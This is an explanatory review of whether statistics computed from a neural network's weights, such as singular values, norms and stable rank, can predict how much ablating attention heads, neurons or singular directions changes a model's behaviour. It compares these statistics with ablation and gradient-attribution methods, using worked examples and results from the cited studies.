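# Can statistics of a neural network's weights predict which of its components matter?

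## Components, weight statistics and behavioural importance

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of matrices, with simple non-linear functions in between. Training sets the entries of those matrices, which are called weights. The finished file contains little besides these numbers, and it doesn't label which matrices matter. To find out how much a network depends on one of its parts, researchers mostly use ablation, in which they remove the part's contribution (by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value from another input) and run the model again to see what changes.

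A component is any part of the network that a researcher can remove separately, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron, a matrix row or a singular direction. Its behavioural importance is the change in a stated measure of behaviour when it is removed by a stated method and the network is tested on stated data. For example, *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) zeroes all outputs of one attention head at every token position and measures the change in the log-probability of the reference answer. The same head may get a different score on different questions.

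Ablation is direct but slow. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads. Removing each head once for each of 20 tasks takes 20,480 evaluations, and testing every pair of heads would take more than half a million evaluations per task. Ablation can also require too much memory. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) maps a model with 6.9 billion parameters from its weights, which it streams through memory piece by piece. Ablation needs the assembled model, so the paper's only intervention at that size was deleting a subspace.

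A weight statistic is a number computed from a model's trained weights alone, without running the model on any data. If such statistics tracked the importance of components, they might replace thousands of model runs. *Beyond Outliers* (2026) already uses data-free scores to decide which layers should keep more numerical precision when a model is compressed. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) discusses using weight statistics to decide which matrices should get the most capacity when a model is adapted to a new task.

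### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe that vector as a residual stream: a running sum to which every layer adds. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) writes the update for token $t$ at layer $\ell$ as

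$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

The first added term comes from the attention layer and the second from the feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term without directly changing the others, though later layers then take the altered total as input.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from some tokens to others, and it has four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ turn the stream vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ of two tokens into a query and a key, whose dot product is a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts a value vector from each token, the head averages these vectors using the attention weights,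 and the output matrix $W_O$ carries the result back into the stream:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

The four matrices enter these formulas only as two products. The QK operator, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV operator, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes when it attends there. Many implementations store a single output matrix for a whole attention layer, so computing one head's OV operator requires first extracting that head's block from the matrix.

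A good reason to compute statistics on the products is that the individual matrices can change without affecting the scores. For example, doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ changes the norm of each matrix but leaves every score the same. Li (2026) points out in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* that a family of such changes leaves the QK operator and the model's behaviour untouched, so the raw entries of the two matrices are partly an accident of training.

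Both operators are large square matrices of low rank, so each acts on only a few independent directions. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds to tens of thousands. Many of the studies use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads. Each head's QK operator in that model is a 768-by-768 matrix with a rank of at most 64.

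The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. In the original transformer it was two matrices with a non-linear function between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions with an additional gate, and some of them improved quality. According to *Prox* (2026), the variant known as SwiGLU is now the most widely adopted, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users. With the stream vector $x$ as a column, it computes

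$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones towards zero. Each entry of the intermediate vector is a neuron. A neuron therefore owns one row of $W_{\text{up}}$, one row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{down}}$: the gate row controls how far the neuron opens, the up row supplies the content, and the down column fixes the direction in which the neuron writes.

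### Singular values and the statistics built on them

Nearly every statistic in this field starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into separate stretching actions. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $W$ by the input $(1,1)$ gives $(4,0)$. The input has length 1.41 and the output has length 4, so $W$ stretches this direction by a factor of 2.83. The perpendicular input $(1,-1)$ becomes $(0,-2)$, a stretch by 1.41. $W$ stretches no direction by more than 2.83 or less than 1.41, and the two outputs are perpendicular, as the inputs were. These two factors are the singular values of $W$, written $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ from largest to smallest. Each has an input direction and an output direction, and the full list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

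The decomposition also writes the matrix as a sum with one piece for each singular value:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is why a singular direction counts as a component. Deleting the weaker one from $W$ leaves only the left-hand piece. The pieces line up with the rows in this example because of the numbers chosen, but they usually don't. When two singular values are equal, the matrix stretches every mixture of their directions by the same factor, so the choice of directions is arbitrary. When they are close, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the directions a long way, so a claim about "the twelfth singular direction" is less reliable the closer the twelfth singular value is to its neighbours.

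Papers on spectra often report eigenvalues instead. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) uses the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$, which are the squared singular values (8 and 2 in the example). People often call each square the energy of its direction. Five statistics follow from these squares.

- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the total energy, $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$. It also equals the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so it needs no decomposition. For $W$ it is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$.
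- The spectral norm is the largest singular value, $\sigma_1 \approx 2.83$: the most that the matrix can stretch any input.
- The stable rank divides the total energy by the largest single share, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2 = 10/8 = 1.25$.
- The leading energy fraction turns that ratio upside down: $\sigma_1^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2 = 0.8$.
- The participation ratio is $(\sum_i \sigma_i^2)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^4 = 100/68 \approx 1.47$. It gives a rough count of the directions that share the energy, and a matrix with $n$ equal singular values scores exactly $n$.

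Stable rank and leading energy fraction carry the same information, so a study that reports both has tested only one idea. The participation ratio can carry different information in larger matrices. Energies of 5 and 5 give a stable rank and a participation ratio of 2. Energies of 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give the same stable rank but a participation ratio of 3.3, because the participation ratio also depends on how the remaining energy is spread.

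Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, divide such numbers into scale metrics and shape metrics. Scale metrics measure how large the spectrum is. Shape metrics, such as the power-law exponents that Martin and Mahoney fit to the spectrum's tail, measure how the spectrum is distributed regardless of its overall size. Two more matrices illustrate the difference. One is $10W$, and the other is $R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, which stretches every input by the same factor.

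| Statistic | Kind | $W$ | $10W$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | scale | 3.16 | 31.6 | 3.16 |
| Spectral norm | scale | 2.83 | 28.3 | 2.24 |
| Stable rank | shape | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Leading energy fraction | shape | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Participation ratio | shape | 1.47 | 1.47 | 2 |

Multiplying by ten moves the norms and nothing else. Going from $W$ to $R$ leaves the Frobenius norm alone and moves every shape metric.

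The border is less clear than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues list stable rank as "Scale/Shape", and in their comparison of whole pretrained models, the size of the weight matrices strongly influenced it. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) states that stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. A head's OV operator in GPT-2 small therefore cannot have a stable rank above 64, whereas a feed-forward matrix in the same model can in principle reach 768, so ranking them together compares unlike things. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that stable rank satisfies none of the fundamental properties of ordinary rank, so the name is also a little misleading.

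Researchers also apply the same formulas to matrices that are not weights. In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) run 2,000 text sequences through a model, estimate the matrix that best maps each layer's input to its output, and summarise that matrix's spectrum. The resulting statistics depend on the text, so although they may well be informative, they cannot show what can be learned from the weights alone.

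### Comparing a statistic with measured importance

The usual way to compare a weight statistic with ablation results is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each value by its position in the list and asks how well the two orders agree: $+1$ means the same order, $-1$ the reverse, and values near 0 mean no consistent upward or downward relation. Suppose five heads have these norms and these increases in the model's error after ablation:

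| Head | Norm | Rank | Error increase | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 0.02 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0.10 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.03 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 |

With no ties, the coefficient is $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a head's two ranks and $n$ is the number of heads. The squared differences sum to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. This is fairly high even though head B, which ranks second by norm, hardly matters. If ablating head A had raised the error by 4.0 instead of 0.40, $\rho$ would still be 0.7, because the ranks would be the same.

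The result also depends on what the weight statistics are compared with. Li computed several statistics of the QK operator for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. One of them, the share of the operator that changes sign when query and key are swapped, correlated at $+0.47$ with how strongly a head attends to the previous token, which is a measure of the head's role. Li then removed this sign-changing part from each head and measured the damage on a task of continuing repeated sequences. None of the statistics predicted the damage, and all correlations were about 0.1 or less in magnitude.

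### Four claims of rising strength

Claims that a weight statistic "finds" or "identifies" important components can mean very different things. Suppose a model has 400 heads, and the OV operator of one head, H, has a leading energy fraction of 0.60, compared with a median of 0.15 across all heads.

The weakest claim is that H's operator puts most of its energy into one direction. This only describes a trained matrix, so no ablation could refute it. Comparison with a random matrix of the same shape makes the claim more interesting, because it suggests that training created the structure. It does not show whether the model uses the structure, and according to *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, earlier spectral work typically did not test this. Descriptions can also claim more than was measured. A table in *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization*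 (2024) describes a fall in matrix entropy, a shape metric, as "more organized and meaningful weight structures". A more concentrated spectrum may count as more organized, but entropy cannot measure whether it is meaningful.

Enrichment is a claim about groups. Suppose a researcher ablates the 40 heads with the highest leading energy fractions, one at a time, then 40 heads drawn at random, and finds 12 important heads in the first group and 4 in the second. Selecting heads by the statistic has tripled the hit rate, which helps in deciding where to look first. But H is one of the 40, and on this evidence it is still more likely to be unimportant than important. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a real comparison between a selected group and a control, though it ablates each group as a whole. Ablating four candidate heads together cut accuracy on a test task from 0.843 to 0.151, while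 ablating four other heads from the same layer left it at 0.847. Ablating the candidates one at a time lowered accuracy by between 0.012 and 0.247, so a group can have a large effect even when some of its members do almost nothing alone.

A ranking claim is a claim that the statistic orders components by importance, including components that weren't used to choose it. The statistic ranks H 15th of 400 before anyone has ablated a head in this model. Ablation later ranks it 20th and puts most of the other heads in a similar order. Unseen components matter because someone who tries thirty statistics on one set of heads will probably find one that fits that set by luck. Even when a ranking holds for unseen components, an engineer can use it to choose which heads to delete first, but not to predict how many can be deleted before the model breaks.

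To replace ablation, the statistic has to predict how much removing a head raises the error. For example, it might predict an increase of 0.08 for head H when ablation gives 0.07, and be off by about 0.01 for the other heads too. How accurate the predictions must be depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to delete every head whose removal raises the error by less than 0.005 gets little help from predictions that are off by 0.01, and will still have to run the ablations.

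## How behavioural importance is measured, and how reliable the measurement is

Researchers need a reliable measure of importance to test whether a weight statistic predicts it. The score from ablating a component depends on what replaces it, which behaviour the researcher records, and whether other components compensate for its loss. Gradient-based methods can also estimate importance, with less computation than ablation, so a weight statistic is useful only if it outperforms them or works where gradients are unavailable.

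### What to put in a component's place

Later layers need some input from every component, so a researcher who removes one has to put another value in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $A(x)$ for a component's normal output on the input $x$, and $M(x,a)$ for the model's prediction when they set that output to $a$. They score the component by the average distance $\mathcal{L}$ between the ablated model's predictions and those of the full model:

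$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\, M(x)\big).$$

The four main methods differ only in the choice of $a$.

| Ablation | Replacement $a$ | What counts as the component's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The whole output, including any part that is the same for every input |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[A(x')]$ | The output's departure from its average |
| Resample | $A(x')$ for a random other input $x'$ | Having the right input's value instead of another's |
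| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x \mathcal{L}(M(x,a), M(x))$ | Whatever no constant can replace |

Suppose a head outputs 10 on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half, and later layers depend only on which of the two values they receive. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, which never occurred in training. Mean ablation replaces it with 11, which also never occurred but is close to the values that did. Resampling replaces it with 10 or 12 at random, so the value is wrong half the time. Optimal ablation searches for the constant that harms the model's performance least.

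Li and Janson distinguish two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never arose in training. Only deletion reflects what the component was contributing. All four replacements are independent of the input, so they delete the same information and their scores differ only because of spoofing. Optimal ablation can never give a higher score than the other three, because it uses the constant that does the least damage. A random replacement does as much damage as its possible values do on average, which cannot be less than the damage done by the best constant.

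The differences are large in practice. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the optimal-ablation score was 33% of the mean-ablation score, 18% of the resampling score and 11% of the zero-ablation score. By their account, nearly nine tenths of the damage measured by zero ablation for the median component is unrelated to the information in that component.

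They also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching sentence with different names. Optimal ablation had the highest rank correlation (0.907), followed by resampling (0.828), mean ablation (0.825) and zero ablation (0.590). Counterfactual ablation isn't a neutral standard, because the matching sentence still carries much of the original information, so the 0.907 shows only that two methods agree. The zero-ablation figure matters more for weight statistics, because a statistic that ranked these components exactly as zero ablation does would have a correlation of only 0.590 with counterfactual ablation. A claim that a statistic predicts ablation damage is therefore incomplete unless the ablation method is specified.

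### Estimating every component from a few passes

Gradient attribution doesn't remove anything. One backward pass through the network computes, for every activation at once, how fast a behaviour measure $F$ would change if that activation moved slightly. Attribution patching multiplies this gradient by the change $\delta$ that an ablation would make to the component's output $a$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the exact effect and its estimate as

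$$\Delta = F(a+\delta) - F(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a F \cdot \delta .$$

Setting $\delta = -a$ estimates the effect of zero ablation. *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that engineers widely use to decide which heads to delete. It multiplies the gradient by the head's output, takes the absolute value, and averages over many inputs, so that positive and negative effects on different inputs don't cancel.

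Attribution patching takes far less computation than ablation. Ablating $k$ components on $n$ prompts takes on the order of $nk$ forward passes, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). Attribution patching scores all components on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *AtP* (2024). For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B, ablation on 100 prompts therefore takes on the order of 100,000 forward passes, while attribution patching on 100 prompt pairs takes 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes.

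| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistic | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 200 | 100 |
| Zero ablation | 102,500 | 0 |
| Optimal ablation | 102,500, plus fitting | Fitting of 1,024 constants |

A weight statistic therefore saves about 300 passes, not 100,000, compared with the data-based method that needs the fewest. Its main advantages are that it needs no prompts, no task definition and no memory for the gradients of a whole model. A researcher who has all of these has little use for a statistic that matches ablation results less closely than attribution patching does.

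However, attribution patching can be very inaccurate. Suppose the behaviour measure is the probability of the right answer, $F(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and a component supplies $a = 5$. Zeroing the component lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.5, a fall of 0.493. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at $a = 5$, which is 0.0066, by the change in $a$, so it estimates a fall of only 0.033. The estimate is about fifteen times too small because the curve is almost flat where the probability is close to 1.

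One remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the original value and the replacement, a method called integrated gradients. In this example, ten points spread evenly between 0 and 5 give 0.493, which is correct to three decimals. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also uses ten steps. According to Zhang and Wang, integrated gradients takes roughly 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

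They propose adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac12 \delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $F$. This takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, so they apply it only to components that a reliability score flags. In the example above, one such correction raises the estimate from 0.033 to only 0.115, because the change from 5 to 0 is too large for a single step. Splitting the change into smaller steps reduces the error, by 82% in their best case (Llama-3.1-8B with five steps).

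To find the source of the error, Zhang and Wang also compared the curvature of the component's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response to the change. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A correction based only on the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

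The errors don't average out over more prompts either. In an example on GPT-2, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error and that each component's error tended to recur in the same direction from prompt to prompt. This regularity makes the errors easy to correct. On a factual-completion task, they ablated components on a few calibration prompts, estimated each component's typical error and subtracted it on other prompts, which cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%. Attribution patching plus a small number of real ablations would be a demanding baseline for a weight statistic.

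### A head-ablation study of GPT-2 small

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) checked what can go wrong when researchers ablate heads one at a time. In the main task, which tests copying, the prompt gives four random words and then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples, used half to select heads and tested on the other half.

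The study began with a mistake in existing code. To remove a head, the code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output, after the output matrix had mixed the heads. For example, if two heads output the single numbers $h_1$ and $h_2$, the output matrix might turn them into $(h_1 + h_2,\; h_1 - h_2)$. Zeroing the first entry gives $(0,\; h_1 - h_2)$, which still contains both heads' outputs. The correct method zeroes $h_1$ before the matrix is applied, which gives $(h_2,\; -h_2)$.

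On GPT-2 small, the scores from the faulty method were nearly uncorrelated with the correct ones (Pearson's $r = 0.057$), and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no heads in common. A researcher who tested a weight statistic against the faulty scores would probably conclude that it was useless, even if it predicted the correct scores well.

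Huang next checked the behaviour measure. GPT-2 small answered 0.0% of simple addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, and an ablation could change that accuracy only by changing the model's top answer. The log-probability of the right answer could rise or fall on both tasks, averaging −7.44 nats (natural-log units) on addition and −0.83 on copying.

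With the correct ablation and log-probability as the measure, all 144 heads ranked in almost the same order on both halves of the copying data ($\rho = 0.974$). Removing one of the five heads that scored highest on the selection half lowered log-probability on the other half by 0.412 nats on average, typically cutting the probability of the right word by about a third. Huang compared these heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers, which averaged 0.051. None of these sets reached 0.412.

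The evidence that the five heads do anything specific to copying is weaker. Removing them hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than it hurt addition, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed a gap at least that large. Huang then ran a larger, pre-planned test with 500 examples per task. The gap shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets had a gap at least that large. The selected heads in DistilGPT2 passed this test, so the failure may be particular to GPT-2 small. Four of GPT-2 small's five selected heads are in the first two layers, where damage can spread to all later layers.

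The whole pipeline for GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on a 10-core Apple M5 processor, with no graphics card, so a weight statistic saves almost no computing time on a model this small. Small models are useful for testing such statistics thoroughly, but any practical benefit would have to come from using them on large models.

The correlation of 0.974 shows only that the ranking of heads stays nearly the same on new examples of one artificial task, under one ablation method. Huang used zero ablation, which agreed least with counterfactual ablation in Li and Janson's comparison. Another method might rank the heads differently and be just as repeatable.

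### Components that matter only together

Ablating components one at a time can miss their importance when two of them do the same job. Suppose a later layer produces the right answer whenever the outputs of two heads add up to at least 1, and each head supplies 1. Removing both heads breaks the model, but removing either one changes nothing, so single ablations give both a score of zero. Gradient-based scores are also zero, because a slight change to either head has no effect.

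Removing heads one at a time can understate their joint importance. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a model with 51 million parameters learned to retrieve a codeword mentioned earlier in the text. Removing four heads together cut its accuracy from 0.843 to 0.151, a drop of 0.692. No single removal took accuracy below 0.596, and the four separate drops add up to 0.366, so the single ablations miss nearly half of the joint effect. Some of that gap may arise because removing a head can lower the model's confidence without changing its top answer, which accuracy doesn't measure. Log-probabilities would help show how much of the gap this explains.

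Testing every possible group of four heads is impractical, because this model's 128 heads form about 10.7 million such groups. The paper found its group by tracking how much each head's output varied across 2,000 examples during training. This variation is a statistic of activations, so the result doesn't show whether the group could have been found from the weights alone.

Self-repair is a related problem, in which other components change what they do after an ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review, describes later components that compensate for a removed one and backup heads that become active only under ablation. Suppose a head normally adds 2.0 to the log-probability of the right word, and when it is removed, a backup head raises its own contribution from 0.1 to 1.5. The measured damage is 0.6. An engineer who wants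 to delete the head needs that number, but someone who wants to explain how the intact model reaches its answer would need the 2.0.

Because of redundancy and self-repair, a component's importance depends on which others are still in the network. Rows of feed-forward layers can interact in the same way. This complicates pruning, where engineers delete many components in sequence. Choi and colleagues deleted heads from BERT, an older language model, in order of their gradient scores. Accuracy held up at first and then fell sharply. Some of the heads deleted during the fall had been attending strongly to the words that decided whether a review was positive, and Choi and colleagues conclude that the gradient score undervalues such heads. They may be right, but strong attention to a word doesn't prove that a head matters. Accuracy would also fall sharply if the heads could substitute for one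 another and the last of them had just been deleted.

If a head has a high value on a weight statistic but removing it alone has no effect, the value may be a false alarm, or the head may be one of a redundant pair. To show redundancy, a researcher has to remove both heads together and compare the effect with that of removing a matched control group.

### How noise caps a correlation

Even a perfect statistic correlates imperfectly with noisy measurements. Suppose each measured score is a true value plus random error, and call the share of the scores' variance that comes from true values their reliability, $R$. If the errors are independent of the true values and of each other, then

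$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y} \;\le\; \sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

A weight statistic is the same every time it is computed from the same file, so its reliability is 1 and only the ablation scores are noisy. If their reliability is 0.64, the expected correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$, and an observed correlation of 0.4 suggests a true correlation of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. In a small sample, chance can push the observed correlation above 0.8.

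Researchers can estimate reliability by measuring importance twice on separate data and correlating the results. Huang's figure of 0.974 implies a ceiling of $\sqrt{0.974} \approx 0.987$, so noise from the choice of examples hides almost nothing there. (The formula strictly applies to Pearson's correlation, and 0.974 is a rank correlation, so this is an approximation.)

The same arithmetic helps in judging negative results, such as Li's correlations of about 0.1 or less between QK statistics and ablation damage. For noise to shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.1, the damage scores would need a reliability of 0.04, meaning they were almost pure noise. Li removed only part of each head's QK operator, and such small effects may be harder to measure than Huang's. Even so, a reliability that low would be surprising on a similar copying task, so noise probably doesn't explain the weak correlations.

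Scores can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Huang's faulty ablation gives the same scores every time it runs on the same examples.

### Heads in retrained models

Retraining a network from different random starting weights can also change how important its components are. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 kinds of small transformer, with 5 copies of each of the two kinds that match GPT-2 small in size and 50 copies of each smaller kind. They matched each head in one copy to the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention pattern on the same prompts, then averaged the similarity over all copies.

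Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The method somewhat overstates stability because it always takes the best available match. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that also shrinks the weights a little at every step, made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well those models predicted text.

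Bali and colleagues found that layers whose query matrices had larger norms, a weight statistic, tended to have less stable heads. The correlations were −0.51 and −0.82 in the two twelve-layer models, and between −0.03 and −0.84 in the eight-layer ones. This is weak evidence, because each model has at most twelve layers. Norm and stability may both simply vary with depth, and the norm of a query matrix on its own is partly arbitrary.

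Stability of attention patterns is different from stability of importance. Bali and colleagues came closest to connecting the two when they zeroed each head in one copy of the model and compared the damage with the head's stability. The correlations within layers were small and noisy, though in later layers the less stable heads tended to matter more. If that trend is real, some of the heads that matter most in a deep model are among the least likely to reappear when someone retrains it.

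*Spectral Probe-Circuits* covers six training runs of its 51-million-parameter model. In one run, the heads that its activation statistic selected for the codeword task were all in the first layer, and in the other five they were all in the last three layers. The paper is inconsistent about whether heads selected in one run matter in another run's model. According to a figure caption, ablating them there has no effect, but a table for one pair of runs shows otherwise. In the second model of that pair, ablating the heads selected in the first run cut accuracy from 0.526 to 0.251, about as much as ablating its own selected heads (0.273). Ablating the second run's heads in the first model had almost no effect.

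Researchers therefore can't carry an importance score from one trained model to another just because the head has the same layer and number. They have to compute the weight statistic and run the ablations on the same trained copy. Retraining also provides a demanding test of weight statistics. A rule such as "heads in the first layer matter most" might work very well in the first of those six runs, but it would miss the late-layer heads in the other five. A useful weight statistic would have to pick out early heads in one run and late heads in the others, using the same rule.

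## Why weights alone do not fix a component's importance

Even perfectly reliable ablation scores can disagree with a weight statistic, because a component's own weights don't determine which inputs reach it or what later layers do with its output, and its importance depends on both.

### Removing one singular direction

In symbols, the singular value decomposition is $W = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$, where the right singular vector $v_k$ is the input direction of piece $k$ and the left singular vector $u_k$ is its output direction, both of length 1. Deleting piece $k$ changes the output for an input $x$ by

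$$Wx - W'x = \sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top}x)\,u_k,$$

where $v_k^{\top}x$ is the input's projection on $v_k$, or how far the input points along that direction. Averaging the squared length of the change over the data gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx - W'x\|^2 = \sigma_k^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v_k^{\top}x)^2\big].$$

The second factor, the input's second moment along $v_k$, depends on the data and on the earlier layers, so $W$ alone does not determine it.

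This formula describes zero ablation. Under mean ablation, the variance replaces the second moment. If the projection is 5 on every input, its second moment is 25 but its variance is 0, so the direction can look vital under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation.

Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10 and 1, and the inputs have second moments of 0.01 and 4 along the two directions.

| Direction | Singular value | Input second moment | Squared change in output | Squared change if a later layer triples the first output |
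|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 9 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first direction has 99% of the matrix's energy, but removing the second causes four times as much squared change in the output. If a later layer triples the first output, the squared change from removing the first direction grows ninefold, so the two effects become 9 and 4. The singular values then give the right order, but only by luck. If the later layer tripled the second output instead, the effects would be 1 and 36.

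*SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which removing a singular value of 0.1 causes an error of 1.1 in a layer's output, while removing one of 0.9 causes an error of only 0.7. The example uses an earlier method that scales the matrix by the average size of each input, so a rough correction for the inputs isn't always enough. SVD-LLM also corrects for correlations between inputs. It multiplies $W$ by a matrix $S$ with $SS^{\top} = XX^{\top}$, where the columns of $X$ are sample inputs, and decomposes $WS$ instead. The error from removing a direction then equals its new singular value.

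Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. When 20% of the parameters of LLaMA-7B, an older model from Meta, were removed, its perplexity rose from 5.68 to 20,061 with the ordinary decomposition and to 7.94 with the corrected one. The correction changes the directions as well as their order, so this comparison doesn't test ranking alone. The ordinary decomposition also did much less damage to LLaMA-65B, the largest model in the family, where it gave a perplexity of 11.27.

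### Adding the effect of later layers

A small error in one layer's output can still do a lot of damage later, and *SVD-LLM* measures only the first. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) criticises this kind of objective for that reason. Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, use a cost with both missing terms. For a single singular direction, and up to a constant factor, it becomes

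$$\text{cost}_k \approx \sigma_k^2 \,\cdot\, v_k^{\top} A\, v_k \,\cdot\, u_k^{\top} G\, u_k, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}], \quad G = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}],$$

where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The second factor is the input's second moment again. The third estimates how sensitive the loss is to changes along $u_k$.

The formula assumes that the change is small, and it averages inputs and sensitivities separately, which can mislead. Suppose the squared projection is 8 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest, while the sensitivity is 0 on the first half and 2 on the rest. The averages are 4 and 1, so the formula gives the direction positive importance, even though it is active only on tokens where later layers do not respond to it.

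The output term still helps in practice. In *Complete-SVD*, Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama-3-8B to 90% of its original size and tested it on web text. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 9.5. Compression raised this to 39.6 with *SVD-LLM*, which uses only the input term, but to only 25.7 with the method of Thoma and colleagues and 22.4 with that of Kalle and colleagues, both of which use both terms. However, a third method with both terms scored 3,828. Thoma and colleagues trace its problems to its use of at most a few hundred gradients, which cover only a few of the directions in which the loss can change. Estimating the terms badly can therefore be far worse than leaving one out.

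Kalle and colleagues also compared two versions of the output term that differ only in how they measure a change in the model's predictions. The first generally gave lower perplexity on text like that used for calibration, while the second always gave lower perplexity on different kinds of text. The right output term therefore depends on which behaviour the researcher wants to preserve.

### When a norm would be exact

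Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, with zero mean and the same variance $a$, and the loss is equally sensitive, by a factor $g$, to changes in every output direction. Then $A = aI$ and $G = gI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and removing direction $k$ has an effect on the loss of $a\,g\,\sigma_k^2$. Ranking directions by singular value therefore gives the same order as ranking them by effect. Removing the whole matrix has an effect of $a\,g\,\|W\|_F^2$, which depends on the weights only through the Frobenius norm. Comparing two matrices by their norms also requires $a \cdot g$ to be the same for both.

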